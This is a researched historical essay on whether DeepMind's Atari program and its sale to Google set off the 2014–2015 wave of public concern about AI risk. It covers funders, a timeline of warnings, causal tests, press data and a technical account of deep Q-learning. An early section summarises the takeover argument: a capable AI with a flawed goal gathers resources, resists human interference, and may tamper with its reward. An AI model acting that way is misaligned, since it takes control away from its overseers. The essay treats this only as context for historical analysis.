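# Why AI risk became a mainstream concern in 2014 and 2015, and whether DeepMind's Atari results and sale to Google set it off

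## What the question is and how a trigger can be recognised

Between April 2014 and December 2015, the idea that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity spread from a few small institutes into newspapers, open letters and research budgets. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates all spoke publicly of the danger, and Musk gave $10 million for research on it. AI was also advancing quickly in this period. DeepMind, a London start-up, had built a program that learned to play Atari video games, and in January 2014 Google announced that it had bought the company. The question is whether the Atari results and the sale set off this wave of warnings, conferences, letters and grants.

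### AI risk before the wave

AI risk here means the danger that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The idea was old by 2013. The University of Cambridge announced a new centre on threats to human survival in late 2012, and the announcement began with a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design better machines. Huw Price, a philosopher and one of the centre's founders, said humans might end up in the position of gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment, not because people hate them.

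By then the argument had a fairly settled form. People build a system that can do most intellectual work as well as they can. That system, or a successor, moves well past human ability, perhaps quickly. Nothing guarantees that its goal is humane, since a very able system could pursue any goal, even a trivial one. And almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to stop people from interfering. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's usual example is a factory AI that must make as many paperclips as possible and ends up turning the Earth into them. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) points out that the machine in this story understands its instructions perfectly well. It pursues exactly the flawed goal that its makers gave it.

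GiveWell, a charity evaluator, found the argument plausible but speculative, and listed reasons for doubt. Narrower tools might change the world before anyone builds such an agent. A badly designed system might tamper with its own reward. Progress past human ability might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

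No step of this argument depends on a particular program or result. The Cambridge announcement mentioned face recognition, automated trading and the steady doubling of computing power, but not deep learning. People held the view for years without any news from a laboratory, so the question is why it spread when it did.

### A very small field

Two institutes did nearly all of the work, and a third was trying to get started.

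Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. For years it ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit. In an April 2013 strategy statement, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into outreach and turn to mathematics, partly because it could not match the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge. The group with the longest record of publicising AI risk was therefore reducing its publicity work a year before the wave of concern began, so a publicity drive by MIRI is an unlikely cause.

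MIRI's money came from a few people. The figures in its *2013 in Review* (2014) add up to about $1.66 million in funding for the year to February 2014. Three donors supplied more than half of that: Jed McCaleb ($525,000, in a cryptocurrency), the investor Peter Thiel ($250,000) and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype ($100,000). The money paid for three full-time researchers, among other things. When MIRI asked its larger donors how they had first found it, 21 of about 35 named Yudkowsky's blog posts. MIRI found it very hard to win new donors outside the circles that already knew the subject.

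Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. It first worked on human enhancement and catastrophic risks in general. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024) recounts that AI became a main topic after Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009 and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The institute had twelve employees and ran on about £700,000 a year, according to the notes in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead 2014). Only some of that money went to AI, and one of the institute's two large projects was a study of risk models with the reinsurance company Amlin.

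The Cambridge project was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Price, Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees announced before they had premises or long-term funding. Beckstead noted that by April 2014, about seventeen months after the announcement, CSER had received £60,000 in seed money from Tallinn and some smaller sums, but that the European Research Council had turned down its large grant application and no research programme had begun.

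AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts the combined spending of FHI and MIRI on AI risk in 2014 at $1.75 million, and describes the two as almost the whole field. The estimate leaves out computer scientists whose work on related problems, such as proving that software meets its specification, was not motivated by AI risk. Few of them took up AI risk itself. GiveWell judged that mainstream computer science paid it limited attention before an open letter of January 2015. An edited transcript that MIRI (2014) published gives some sense of the field's size. Five people met in October 2013 to discuss the institute's strategy, and the three guests were a charity evaluator, a graduate student and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

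This small world was well connected, however. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011. Tallinn funded work at both MIRI and CSER. Hawking had joined CSER's advisory board by the summer of 2013, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study*. The University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014) shows that Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark were also advisers by September 2014. Some of the people who spoke out could therefore have learned the argument through these connections, independently of the Atari results.

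### Deep learning and reinforcement learning

Deep learning trains a neural network with many layers on large amounts of data. Simple units in each layer multiply the numbers they receive by adjustable weights, add up the products and pass on a result. During training, the software compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough examples, the network learns to detect features, such as edges or shapes in a photograph, that programmers once had to specify by hand. In 2012 a deep network won the yearly contest on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, by a wide margin.

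In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise the total reward it can expect over time, without being given the right answers. DeepMind's Atari program, the deep Q-network (DQN), combined the two methods, with the game's score as the reward.

Reinforcement learning is also directly relevant to the argument about AI risk. In February 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told GiveWell that anyone who trains a machine by reward must first define when to give the reward, and that the paperclip problem applies to that definition as much as to a goal written by hand. Someone who already knew the argument could have seen DQN as a small, harmless example of the kind of system it describes, but evidence is needed to show that this influenced anyone.

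### Two sequences and five explanations

Google's purchase became public on 26 January 2014, and the first warnings of the wave came in April. The closeness is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. From 2012 onwards deep learning produced striking results so often that a wave starting in almost any month would have had one shortly before it. Other things happened in those months as well, and at least five explanations fit the calendar roughly:

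- Public results in deep learning, above all on ImageNet and Atari, convinced people that powerful AI was closer than they had thought.
- The technology companies' race to hire researchers, and the price that Google paid for DeepMind, showed that serious money expected rapid progress.
- A few investors and advisers with private access to DeepMind saw or heard things that alarmed them, and they then alarmed others.
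- Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, gave the argument a form that prominent readers could take up and repeat.
- Organisers and donors, in particular the new Future of Life Institute (FLI) near Boston, brought famous names, researchers and money together.

Two or three of these explanations may be true together, each describing a different stage in how concern about AI developed. An investor might have heard about DeepMind's work in private and then found in Bostrom's book the words for a worry he already had. Evidence against one explanation therefore does not automatically support another.

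An event or circumstance can play one of three roles in the wave of concern. A trigger is an event without which the wave would not have begun when it did. A background condition is a lasting state of affairs that made the wave possible without fixing its date. MIRI and FHI are a clear example. Both had been making the argument for years, so their existence cannot by itself explain why the change came in 2014 rather than in 2008 or 2012. An amplifier enlarged the wave after it had begun. Musk's $10 million grant, announced in January 2015, can only be an amplifier because the wave had started the previous April, however much the grant did for the field. Much of the disagreement about what "caused" the wave may come from people having different roles in mind.

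### Five tests

An event that triggered the wave should pass five tests:

1. The event came before the warnings that it is supposed to explain.
2. The people who spoke out knew of it.
3. A channel led from the event to them, such as a meeting, a friend, a book or a news story.
4. They named it as a reason.
5. Similar events and similar warnings at other times had the results one would expect if the explanation were true.

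The test of order should use the date of a decision rather than the date of the publication that came from it. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, but Bostrom was already working on what became the book in 2009, before DeepMind existed. The Atari results therefore can't have prompted him to write it, though they could have helped it find readers.

A person may also have acted after talking to a friend whom the event had alarmed. In that case, the friend must have known of the event, and its influence reached the person through the conversation.

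Stated reasons are the most direct evidence of motive. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists "confessions" among the typical observations researchers use to reconstruct the causes of a single case. But people forget, and they prefer to give respectable reasons rather than accidental ones, so a reason given at the time deserves more weight than one recalled ten years later. Someone who had seen a confidential demonstration might also have had good cause not to mention it, so silence is weak evidence either way.

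Comparing 2014 with other periods guards against explanations that fit 2014 only because they were made to fit it. If impressive results reliably cause alarm, other impressive results should have caused it too, and if famous names are enough to spread a warning, earlier warnings from well-known people should have spread. The comparison is difficult because any two periods differ in more than one respect.

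The test of order proves little on its own, as an invented example shows. In April a small-town cinema showed a documentary about road deaths, and in May the town council voted to put traffic lights at a dangerous junction. A local reporter connected the two. The film passes the test of order but fails the other four. No councillor had seen the film or heard of it, and nobody from the audience had written to the council. Every councillor who explained the vote mentioned a crash at the junction in February. The same film ran in four neighbouring towns, and none of them put up lights. This council had also installed lights elsewhere the year before, again after a crash.

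That example is unusually clear-cut. With a single historical case, it is generally easier to rule an explanation out than to prove one, because a trigger has to meet several conditions and clearly failing any one of them is enough to dismiss it. An event that came too late cannot be the trigger, whatever the other evidence. The political scientist Mahoney distinguishes "hoop tests", which a hypothesis must pass to survive, from "smoking gun tests", which go a long way towards confirming it. The tests of order, knowledge and channel are hoop tests. A plain statement such as "I spoke out because of this" comes closest to a smoking gun, but according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, passing a smoking gun test weakens the alternatives without definitively ruling them out.

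Proving that an event was a trigger would require knowing what would have happened without it, and nobody can rerun 2014 with DeepMind unsold or Bostrom's book unwritten. If the sale and the book would each have been enough to start the wave at about the same time, it would also have begun then with either one missing. By the strict definition, neither would be a trigger, even though both pushed towards it.

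Ruling out explanations also has limits. Mahoney warns that when the facts are in doubt, both kinds of test become straw-in-the-wind tests, which can count somewhat for or against a hypothesis but can't settle it. The facts are most in doubt for private conversations. An explanation that rests on newspaper coverage can be ruled out if the coverage came too late, but one that rests on what a founder told an investor over dinner may survive only because nobody wrote it down.

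## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 in order of date

A capability event is a dated result, demonstration or deal that showed AI had become more capable, or that people took as evidence that it had. The table lists the main capability events from January 2013 to December 2015 alongside the public warnings and the meetings, letters and funding that followed them.

| Date | Warnings and what followed them | Capability events |
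|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | | Google buys DNNresearch, the company of the team that won the 2012 ImageNet contest |
| August 2013 | Stuart Russell speaks about the danger on a panel at an AI conference | |
| 21 November 2013 | The book trade press reports that Oxford University Press has signed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | |
| December 2013 | | DeepMind posts its first paper on the Atari program; Facebook hires the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun to run a new laboratory |
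| 26 January 2014 | | News breaks that Google has bought DeepMind |
| 12 April 2014 | Musk jokes about dangerous AI in a video for *Inc.* magazine | |
| April 2014, by the 22nd | Hawking, Russell and two physicists publish an article in the Huffington Post | |
| 1 May 2014 | The Independent prints the same article | |
| 17 June 2014 | Musk tells the business channel CNBC that AI could be dangerous | |
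| 3 July 2014 | *Superintelligence* goes on sale in Britain | |
| 3 August 2014 | Musk tweets that AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | |
| Early September 2014 | *Superintelligence* goes on sale in the United States | |
| 6 October 2014 | Musk talks about self-improving AI at a *Vanity Fair* event | |
| 20 October 2014 | | DeepMind posts a paper on the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a separate memory |
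| 24 October 2014 | Musk says at MIT that "we are summoning the demon" | |
| Mid-November 2014 | A comment by Musk appears on the website Edge and then disappears | |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race | |
| 2–5 January 2015 | FLI holds its conference in Puerto Rico | |
| January 2015 | FLI publishes its open letter; Musk gives $10 million; Gates says he is concerned | |
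| 26 February 2015 | | The journal *Nature* publishes DeepMind's Atari results |
| March 2015 | Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, voices concern | |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI names the 37 research teams that will share about $7 million | |
| Late July 2015 | FLI publishes an open letter against autonomous weapons | |
| October 2015 | | DeepMind's AlphaGo beats a professional Go player in a private match, made public in January 2016 |
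| December 2015 | Musk and others launch OpenAI, a research company with $1 billion in pledges | A Microsoft network with 152 layers wins the ImageNet contest |

### Which dates are uncertain

The start of the wave depends on what counts as a warning. The earliest of Musk's statements on AI listed by Emerj, a website about AI in business, is in an *Inc.* video of 12 April 2014. The investor Steve Jurvetson mentions in the video that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has a computer cluster named after the fictional firm that builds the murderous network in the *Terminator* films. Musk touches on some of the ideas he later argued seriously, but the tone is playful and few people seem to have noticed, so it is hard to treat the video as the start of public concern.

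The article by Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek is a much better candidate. The blogger Eugene Wei had quoted it in *We should take Skynet seriously* by 22 April. The British printing, *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), appeared in the Independent with the date 1 May. It differs from the earlier one only in small cuts and changes of wording, so the two count as one warning. *Stephen Hawking* opens with *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman AI that was then in cinemas. The film may well have determined the week the article appeared, so the interval between any capability event and the article may partly reflect the studio's release schedule.

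Musk's CNBC interview is easy to date because Weiss (2014), in *Elon Musk*, wrote about it the next day. The British publication date of Bostrom's book comes from the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014). Sources differ on the American edition. ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) gives 1 September, while a mailing-list post by BillK (2014), *Superintelligence*, gives 3 September, from Amazon's listing. Either way, Musk recommended the book about a month before Americans could buy it. The tweets reproduced in Pasick (2014), *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, are dated 3 August. Emerj gives 2–3 August, probably because of time zones.

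The deleted comment appeared under a discussion called "The Myth of AI". Its text survives because a reader copied it about a day later into *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the comment, Musk, or someone using his name, wrote that "something seriously dangerous" might happen within five years, or ten at most. One forum member suspected an impostor. Another then pointed to a press report that the comment was genuine, and International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* also cites a confirmation from Musk's spokespeople. The story had reached the general press by 18 November, when Bednar covered it for the science site redOrbit.

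The Puerto Rico conference ran from 2 to 5 January 2015, according to FLI's review of its own year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), though some later accounts put it in 2014. Conn writes that Musk announced his gift at the end of the conference, while Emerj lists it under 15 January. Both dates could be right, since he may have told the participants first and the public ten days later.

### How the warnings became news

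Musk and Hawking were famous throughout 2014, but their first warnings got a fairly quiet reception. Emerj's list of statements also records how the press responded to each one. Musk's CNBC interview drew little attention. A partial transcript in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion, may partly explain why. When the hosts asked what dangers anyone could do something about, Musk answered "I don't know."

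Wikipedia's *Superintelligence* cites reviews of Bostrom's book in the Financial Times of 13 July and the Guardian of 17 July, both before Musk mentioned the book. Twitter users shared or favourited Musk's August tweet thousands of times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk*. CBS and other outlets reported on it the next day. Emerj still judged that it didn't cause much of a stir at first.

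Press coverage jumped after Musk's appearance at MIT on 24 October. Live Science reported from the event in *Elon Musk* (2014) that he was answering an audience question at an aerospace conference. The Washington Post covered the answer before the video was online, and three days later Kedmey (2014) repeated it for readers of Time and Fortune in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Emerj calls the episode the first "press-bomb" on the subject and notes that many of the articles had far more readers than the video had viewers. In November, according to a commenter on LessWrong, the comedian Stephen Colbert made fun of Musk's warnings on television.

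By then people were also responding to the warnings. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) describes the Edge discussion as partly a reply to Bostrom's book and to the much-repeated comments of Musk and Hawking. The warnings led to a debate, which led to Musk's deleted comment and then to more headlines. The interview in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* followed two weeks later, and Payne (2014), in *Hawking*, shared it on a robotics site on 2 December. Hawking was answering a question about his new communication system. Warnings can keep generating news for a while without any further progress in AI, so the later ones are poor evidence about what started the earlier ones.

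The first serious warning came in April 2014, but the subject became a big news story only in late October. Both dates need explaining, and an explanation of one may not account for the other. For instance, Musk's choice of the word "demon" probably contributed a good deal to the October headlines, but it can't have influenced what Hawking and his co-authors wrote in April.

### What the signatures measure

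FLI's figures for 2015 are large for a subject that had only two established institutes a year earlier. About 80 people came to Puerto Rico, and nearly all of them signed the open letter. Thousands more signed it afterwards, and Conn lists fifteen outlets that covered it, including WIRED and the Financial Times. Nearly 300 research groups or individuals applied for grants from Musk's money. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people signed the letter against autonomous weapons.

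These numbers come from an organisation describing its own success, though there is no particular reason to doubt them. The larger problem is that they overstate how many researchers shared Musk's fear. The January letter asked for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which someone who thought catastrophe very unlikely could also support. The July letter concerned weapons that select and attack targets, a different and more immediate danger than AI that escapes human control. LeCun signed it, and in December he told a symposium that he saw no reason to build a drive for self-preservation into machines, as Conn (2015) reported in *The AI Wars*. The signatures do show that by mid-2015 researchers were willing to sign public statements about the dangers of AI.

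Conn also wrote that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015, but that by December most acknowledged it deserved some thought. This impression came from one symposium, which FLI had helped to organise. The general press reached a similar view. In late December the Washington Post ran a long article, which Slashdot shared with a technical readership in *The AI Anxiety*. Conn concluded from the article that the movement had gone mainstream in 2015.

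### Thirty years of New York Times articles

For their 2016 paper *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Ethan Fast, then at Stanford, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000, and paid three people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to read each one. The readers rated how closely the paragraph concerned AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed, including the concern that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems.

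Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009. Their share of the newspaper in 2016 was more than four times the 2009 level, according to *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary that Fast posted under the pen name unignorant (2017). Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds became more common after 2009. The warnings of 2014 and 2015 evidently did not make coverage gloomy overall, although "doomsday" was among the subject keywords most closely tied to AI articles in 2010–2015.

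The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control did grow, reaching more than three times its level in the 1980s. The number of AI articles had also multiplied after 2009, so the newspaper's readers met this fear more often than the share alone suggests. Fast and Horvitz then trained a program on their labelled paragraphs to recognise the same fear, and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The trend there was similar. In a check of 100 posts, 80% of those the program flagged did express the fear.

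Fast and Horvitz say only that the worry rose in "recent years", but the article they quote as an example dates from 2009. It reported that a group of computer scientists was debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. The group had met at Asilomar in California, and Horvitz was one of its chairs. A major newspaper was therefore reporting the worry five years before the warnings of 2014. The general growth in AI coverage also began before DeepMind existed and before the ImageNet result of 2012. Fast and Horvitz call the cause of that growth unclear, but note that it followed both a revival of neural networks and the newspaper's front-page story about the Asilomar meeting.

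The study is less help with the wave itself, for several reasons:

- It counts by year, so it cannot separate January 2014 from October 2014, which is the distinction that matters most here.
- The readers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. A handful of articles about Musk could move the figure for a whole year.
- One reader's tick was enough to count. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs turned out not to express it. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases.
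- The definition of losing control explicitly covers scenarios from films such as *Ex Machina*, so a film review could count as worry.

It is also one newspaper, and a newspaper's coverage is an imperfect guide to what its readers think. The Reddit comparison helps somewhat with the last problem but not with the first.

### The intervals, and what they rule out

The next table shows the time, to the nearest month, between each of the main candidates and both the Hawking article of April 2014 and Musk's remark at MIT that October.

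| Event | Distance from the first serious warning | Distance from the October headlines |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet result (October 2012) | 18 months before | 24 months before |
| First Atari paper (December 2013) | 4 months before | 10 months before |
| News of the DeepMind sale (January 2014) | 3 months before | 9 months before |
| *Superintelligence* in British shops (July 2014) | 2 months after | 4 months before |
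| Puerto Rico conference (January 2015) | 8 months after | 2 months after |
| Atari results in *Nature* (February 2015) | 10 months after | 4 months after |

The *Nature* paper came too late to set off the concern about AI risk. When it appeared, the conference was over, the open letter was out, Musk had given his money and Gates had spoken. But it made the Atari program widely known, so people looking back could easily credit it with starting a wave of concern that was already ten months old. The claim that the Atari results set off that wave has to rest on the much less prominent paper of December 2013, or on what people saw in private. Like Musk's gift, the conference and the letter can only have amplified the concern, though the people behind them may have had an influence earlier. The Hawking article already lists FLI among the institutes working on the problem, and Tegmark, one of FLI's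 founders, co-wrote it.

Bostrom's book came out too late to have prompted the April article, but it was on sale well before October, and people could have read drafts before it was published. Oxford University Press had signed the book by 21 November 2013, about a month before the first Atari paper and two months before news of the sale, so neither event can explain why the publisher wanted it.

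Two of the people who gave warnings also seem to have been worried before the sale. Russell spoke on his conference panel in August 2013. Musk invested in DeepMind while it was still independent, and he told CNBC that he did so to "keep an eye on what's going on" and not for profit. He said this months after the sale, but if he described his motive correctly, he was already worried before it. The sale could still have persuaded him that it was time to say so publicly.

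## The Atari and ImageNet results as the cause

By April 2014, two lines of published work could have convinced people that powerful AI was closer than they had thought. Deep networks had become much better at recognising objects in photographs, and DeepMind's preprint of December 2013 described a program that had taught itself to play video games.

The case for the Atari work is stronger because it looked like a first step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Unlike a chess program, which contains the rules of chess and can do nothing else, DQN started without the rules of any game. It received the pixels on the screen, the score and a list of possible moves, which is about what a person has when trying an unfamiliar arcade game. The same design learned to play table tennis, car racing and submarine combat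 games. Choi quotes Hassabis in *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch* as saying that nobody had built such "a single general-learning system" before.

DQN also acted on what was on the screen, whereas an ImageNet network only labels pictures. DQN chose its moves to collect as much reward as it could, like the machines in the argument about AI risk. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls this step from pixels to actions a major achievement.

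People who knew the field's history had a further reason to be impressed. About twenty years earlier, TD-Gammon, a program that learned by playing against itself, had reached a superhuman level at backgammon. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) recounts that attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case. Others showed that training a neural network in a similar way could make its estimates diverge, so most of the field turned to simpler methods. The DeepMind team did not have this problem in any of its experiments. An informed reader could reasonably have concluded that a long-standing obstacle had been overcome, and that the same method might achieve much more with larger networks and faster computers.

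### How the deep Q-network learns

At each step the program is in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*. DQN uses the last four frames as the state, because a single frame of the bat-and-ball game Breakout, for example, doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Each frame is converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The actions are the 4 to 18 joystick and button moves the game allows. The reward is the change in score, but in training the team counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring.

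The program learns a number, called the Q-value, for each action in each state. Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and plays as well as possible from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With correct Q-values, the program could play as well as possible by always choosing the action with the highest value.

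The first Q-values are arbitrary. Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989, improves them after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the state that follows the move, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available there. The target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), adds the reward just received to the program's own estimate of future reward. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target.

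Take a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, and suppose that the Q-value for moving left is 0.50. The program moves left and scores, so the reward is 1. In the new state the Q-values are 0.60 for left, 0.80 for staying still and 0.30 for right. The highest is 0.80, which gives:

- Target: 1 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 1.72
- Error: 1.72 − 0.50 = 1.22
- New Q-value for moving left: 0.50 + 0.1 × 1.22 = 0.622

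The previous move scored nothing, but it led to the state in which moving left is now worth 0.622. If moving left is the best action there, the previous move has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 0.622, or about 0.56. If its old Q-value was 0.40, it rises to about 0.416. Over many games, value spreads backwards from the moves that score to the earlier moves that lead to them.

A game has far too many possible screens for a table of Q-values, so DQN uses a neural network to compute them. The four frames go in, and one Q-value for each action comes out. Instead of changing one entry in a table, training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error:

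(r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

The same weights produce every Q-value, so each adjustment also changes the estimates for similar screens. This lets the network handle screens that did not appear in training, but it also makes training unstable. DeepMind used two techniques to reduce this instability.

The first is experience replay. The program stores its latest million moves, each with the reward and the states before and after it, and trains on batches of 32 drawn at random. Without replay, it would learn from long runs of nearly identical frames, and a program that favoured moving left would get most of its examples from the left of the screen.

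DeepMind added the second device, a separate target network, in the version that *Nature* published in 2015. In the preprint's algorithm, the network being trained also supplies the targets, so every update changes them. The 2015 version computes targets with a copy of the network and refreshes the copy only every 10,000 updates.

Replay mattered more than the separate target network. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* calls replay critical to the program's success. In DeepMind's tests for the *Nature* paper, the full program averaged about 317 points in Breakout, compared with 241 without the target network and 10 without replay.

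The program must also sometimes try moves that don't look best, or it will never discover better ones. DQN starts by moving entirely at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random moves falls to a tenth, where it stays for the rest of training.

### What the two papers reported

The preprint covers seven games. The table gives average scores for random play, the better of two earlier reinforcement-learning programs, and DQN, along with a human player's median score.

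| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the two earlier learners on all seven games, usually by a lot. It beat all previous approaches on only six, according to the preprint's summary, because an evolutionary program that was given the positions of objects scored 1,720 points in its best game of Space Invaders, against 1,075 in DQN's best.

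DQN beat the human player on Breakout, Enduro and Pong. Mnih and colleagues call this player an expert, but the player's scores come from about two hours of play on each game. They describe DQN as close to human performance on Beam Rider, where its score was 55% of the human's. On Q\*bert and Seaquest, it scored about a tenth of the human's total or less. The team says the games DQN did badly at need a strategy that extends over a long time.

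The claim that one unchanged program learned all the games is nearly true. The team changed only one setting, for Space Invaders. DQN normally used every fourth frame, but the timing of the game's blinking lasers made them invisible at that interval, so the team switched to every third. More importantly, although the design stayed the same, each game needed a new network trained from scratch, and a network trained on Pong could not play Breakout. DQN was a general method for training networks to play individual games, which is some way from a machine that can do many things at once.

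The *Nature* paper of February 2015 extended the work to 49 games, and DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement-learning methods on 43 of them. To compare DQN with people, DeepMind used a scale on which random play counts as 0% and a professional games tester as 100%. DQN passed 75% on 29 games and reached more than 1,300% on Breakout. But it trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play, while the tester had practised for about two hours.

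The scale also shows how much the result depended on the game. DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores an underground temple. The first points come from picking up a key, and to reach it the player has to climb down ladders, jump across a gap and avoid a rolling skull, in the right order and without dying. Random moves almost never get that far. Without any reward, the program's estimates and the targets it learns from all stay near zero, so it has no basis for preferring one move to another.

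Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, got better results by starting the program from points that human players had reached. But this gave up some of the independence that had made the original work impressive. According to *Learning to Play*, a paper reporting success on 57 games did not appear until 2020.

The argument about AI risk concerns an AI that pursues a distant goal through many steps that bring no immediate reward, such as gathering resources. DQN was good at fast reactions but poor at this kind of planning, which is a reason to find its Atari results less alarming. Someone worried about the direction of progress could answer that the program's limits in 2013 were weak evidence about what its successors could do. By that reasoning, the speed of improvement matters more than the level of ability, and outsiders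 could measure that speed most easily on ImageNet.

### The ImageNet error rates

In the ImageNet contest a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It may make five guesses for each picture, and the top-five error is the share of pictures for which all five are wrong. The best figures fell quickly:

| Date | Network | Top-five error |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 15.3% |
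| Late 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | 11.2% |
| September 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% |
| Early February 2015 | Microsoft Research | 4.9% |
| Mid-February 2015 | Google | 4.8% |

The first two networks had extra pictures to train on, and the last two results came from outside the yearly contest. The runner-up in 2012, which did not use deep learning, had an error rate of 26.2%.

The human error rate usually cited for ImageNet is about 5%. It comes mainly from Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who sorted 1,500 of the test pictures and got 5.1% wrong. A second person with less practice got 12% wrong on a smaller sample. The categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which are hard for most people to tell apart but fairly easy for a network trained on enough examples. A network with a lower error rate than Karpathy's therefore didn't necessarily understand pictures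 better than he did.

Karpathy's estimate of human error came out in September 2014, and the first networks beat it in February 2015, after the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's gift. News that machines had overtaken people at recognising objects therefore came too late to have started the concern about AI risk. In April 2014, people knew that the best error rate had fallen from about 26% to about 11% in little more than a year. Specialists found this remarkable, but it was a result in a technical contest with no obvious human benchmark for comparison.

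### Who had heard of the Atari program by April 2014

DeepMind presented the preprint in December 2013 at a deep-learning workshop of NIPS, a machine-learning conference, at Lake Tahoe. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, attended the workshop and sat on a panel. Braun (2013), who had followed the conference on social networks, called his attendance "pretty remarkable" in *Mark Zuckerberg NIPS*. The recording of DeepMind's talk, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2014), went online only the following October and has drawn about 5,100 views.

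Press coverage of the program from before the sale is hard to find. Coverage began immediately after the sale, but the first reports included little about the science. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), published on 27 January, took its description of the firm from DeepMind's one-page website. Four days later, ETCentric's *Deep Learning* (2014) still called it "unclear what DeepMind does exactly".

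The fullest early account of the Atari work is probably MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), published on 29 January. It explains reinforcement learning, gives the results for the seven games correctly and mentions the weak ones. But the article is mainly about the competition for researchers, and it covers the Atari work in one paragraph near the end. It quotes Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher in Montreal, as saying that scientists in the field already knew DeepMind's people well. A week later, Kopytoff's Fortune article *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) described the preprint in a few sentences, as a hint of what Google had bought.

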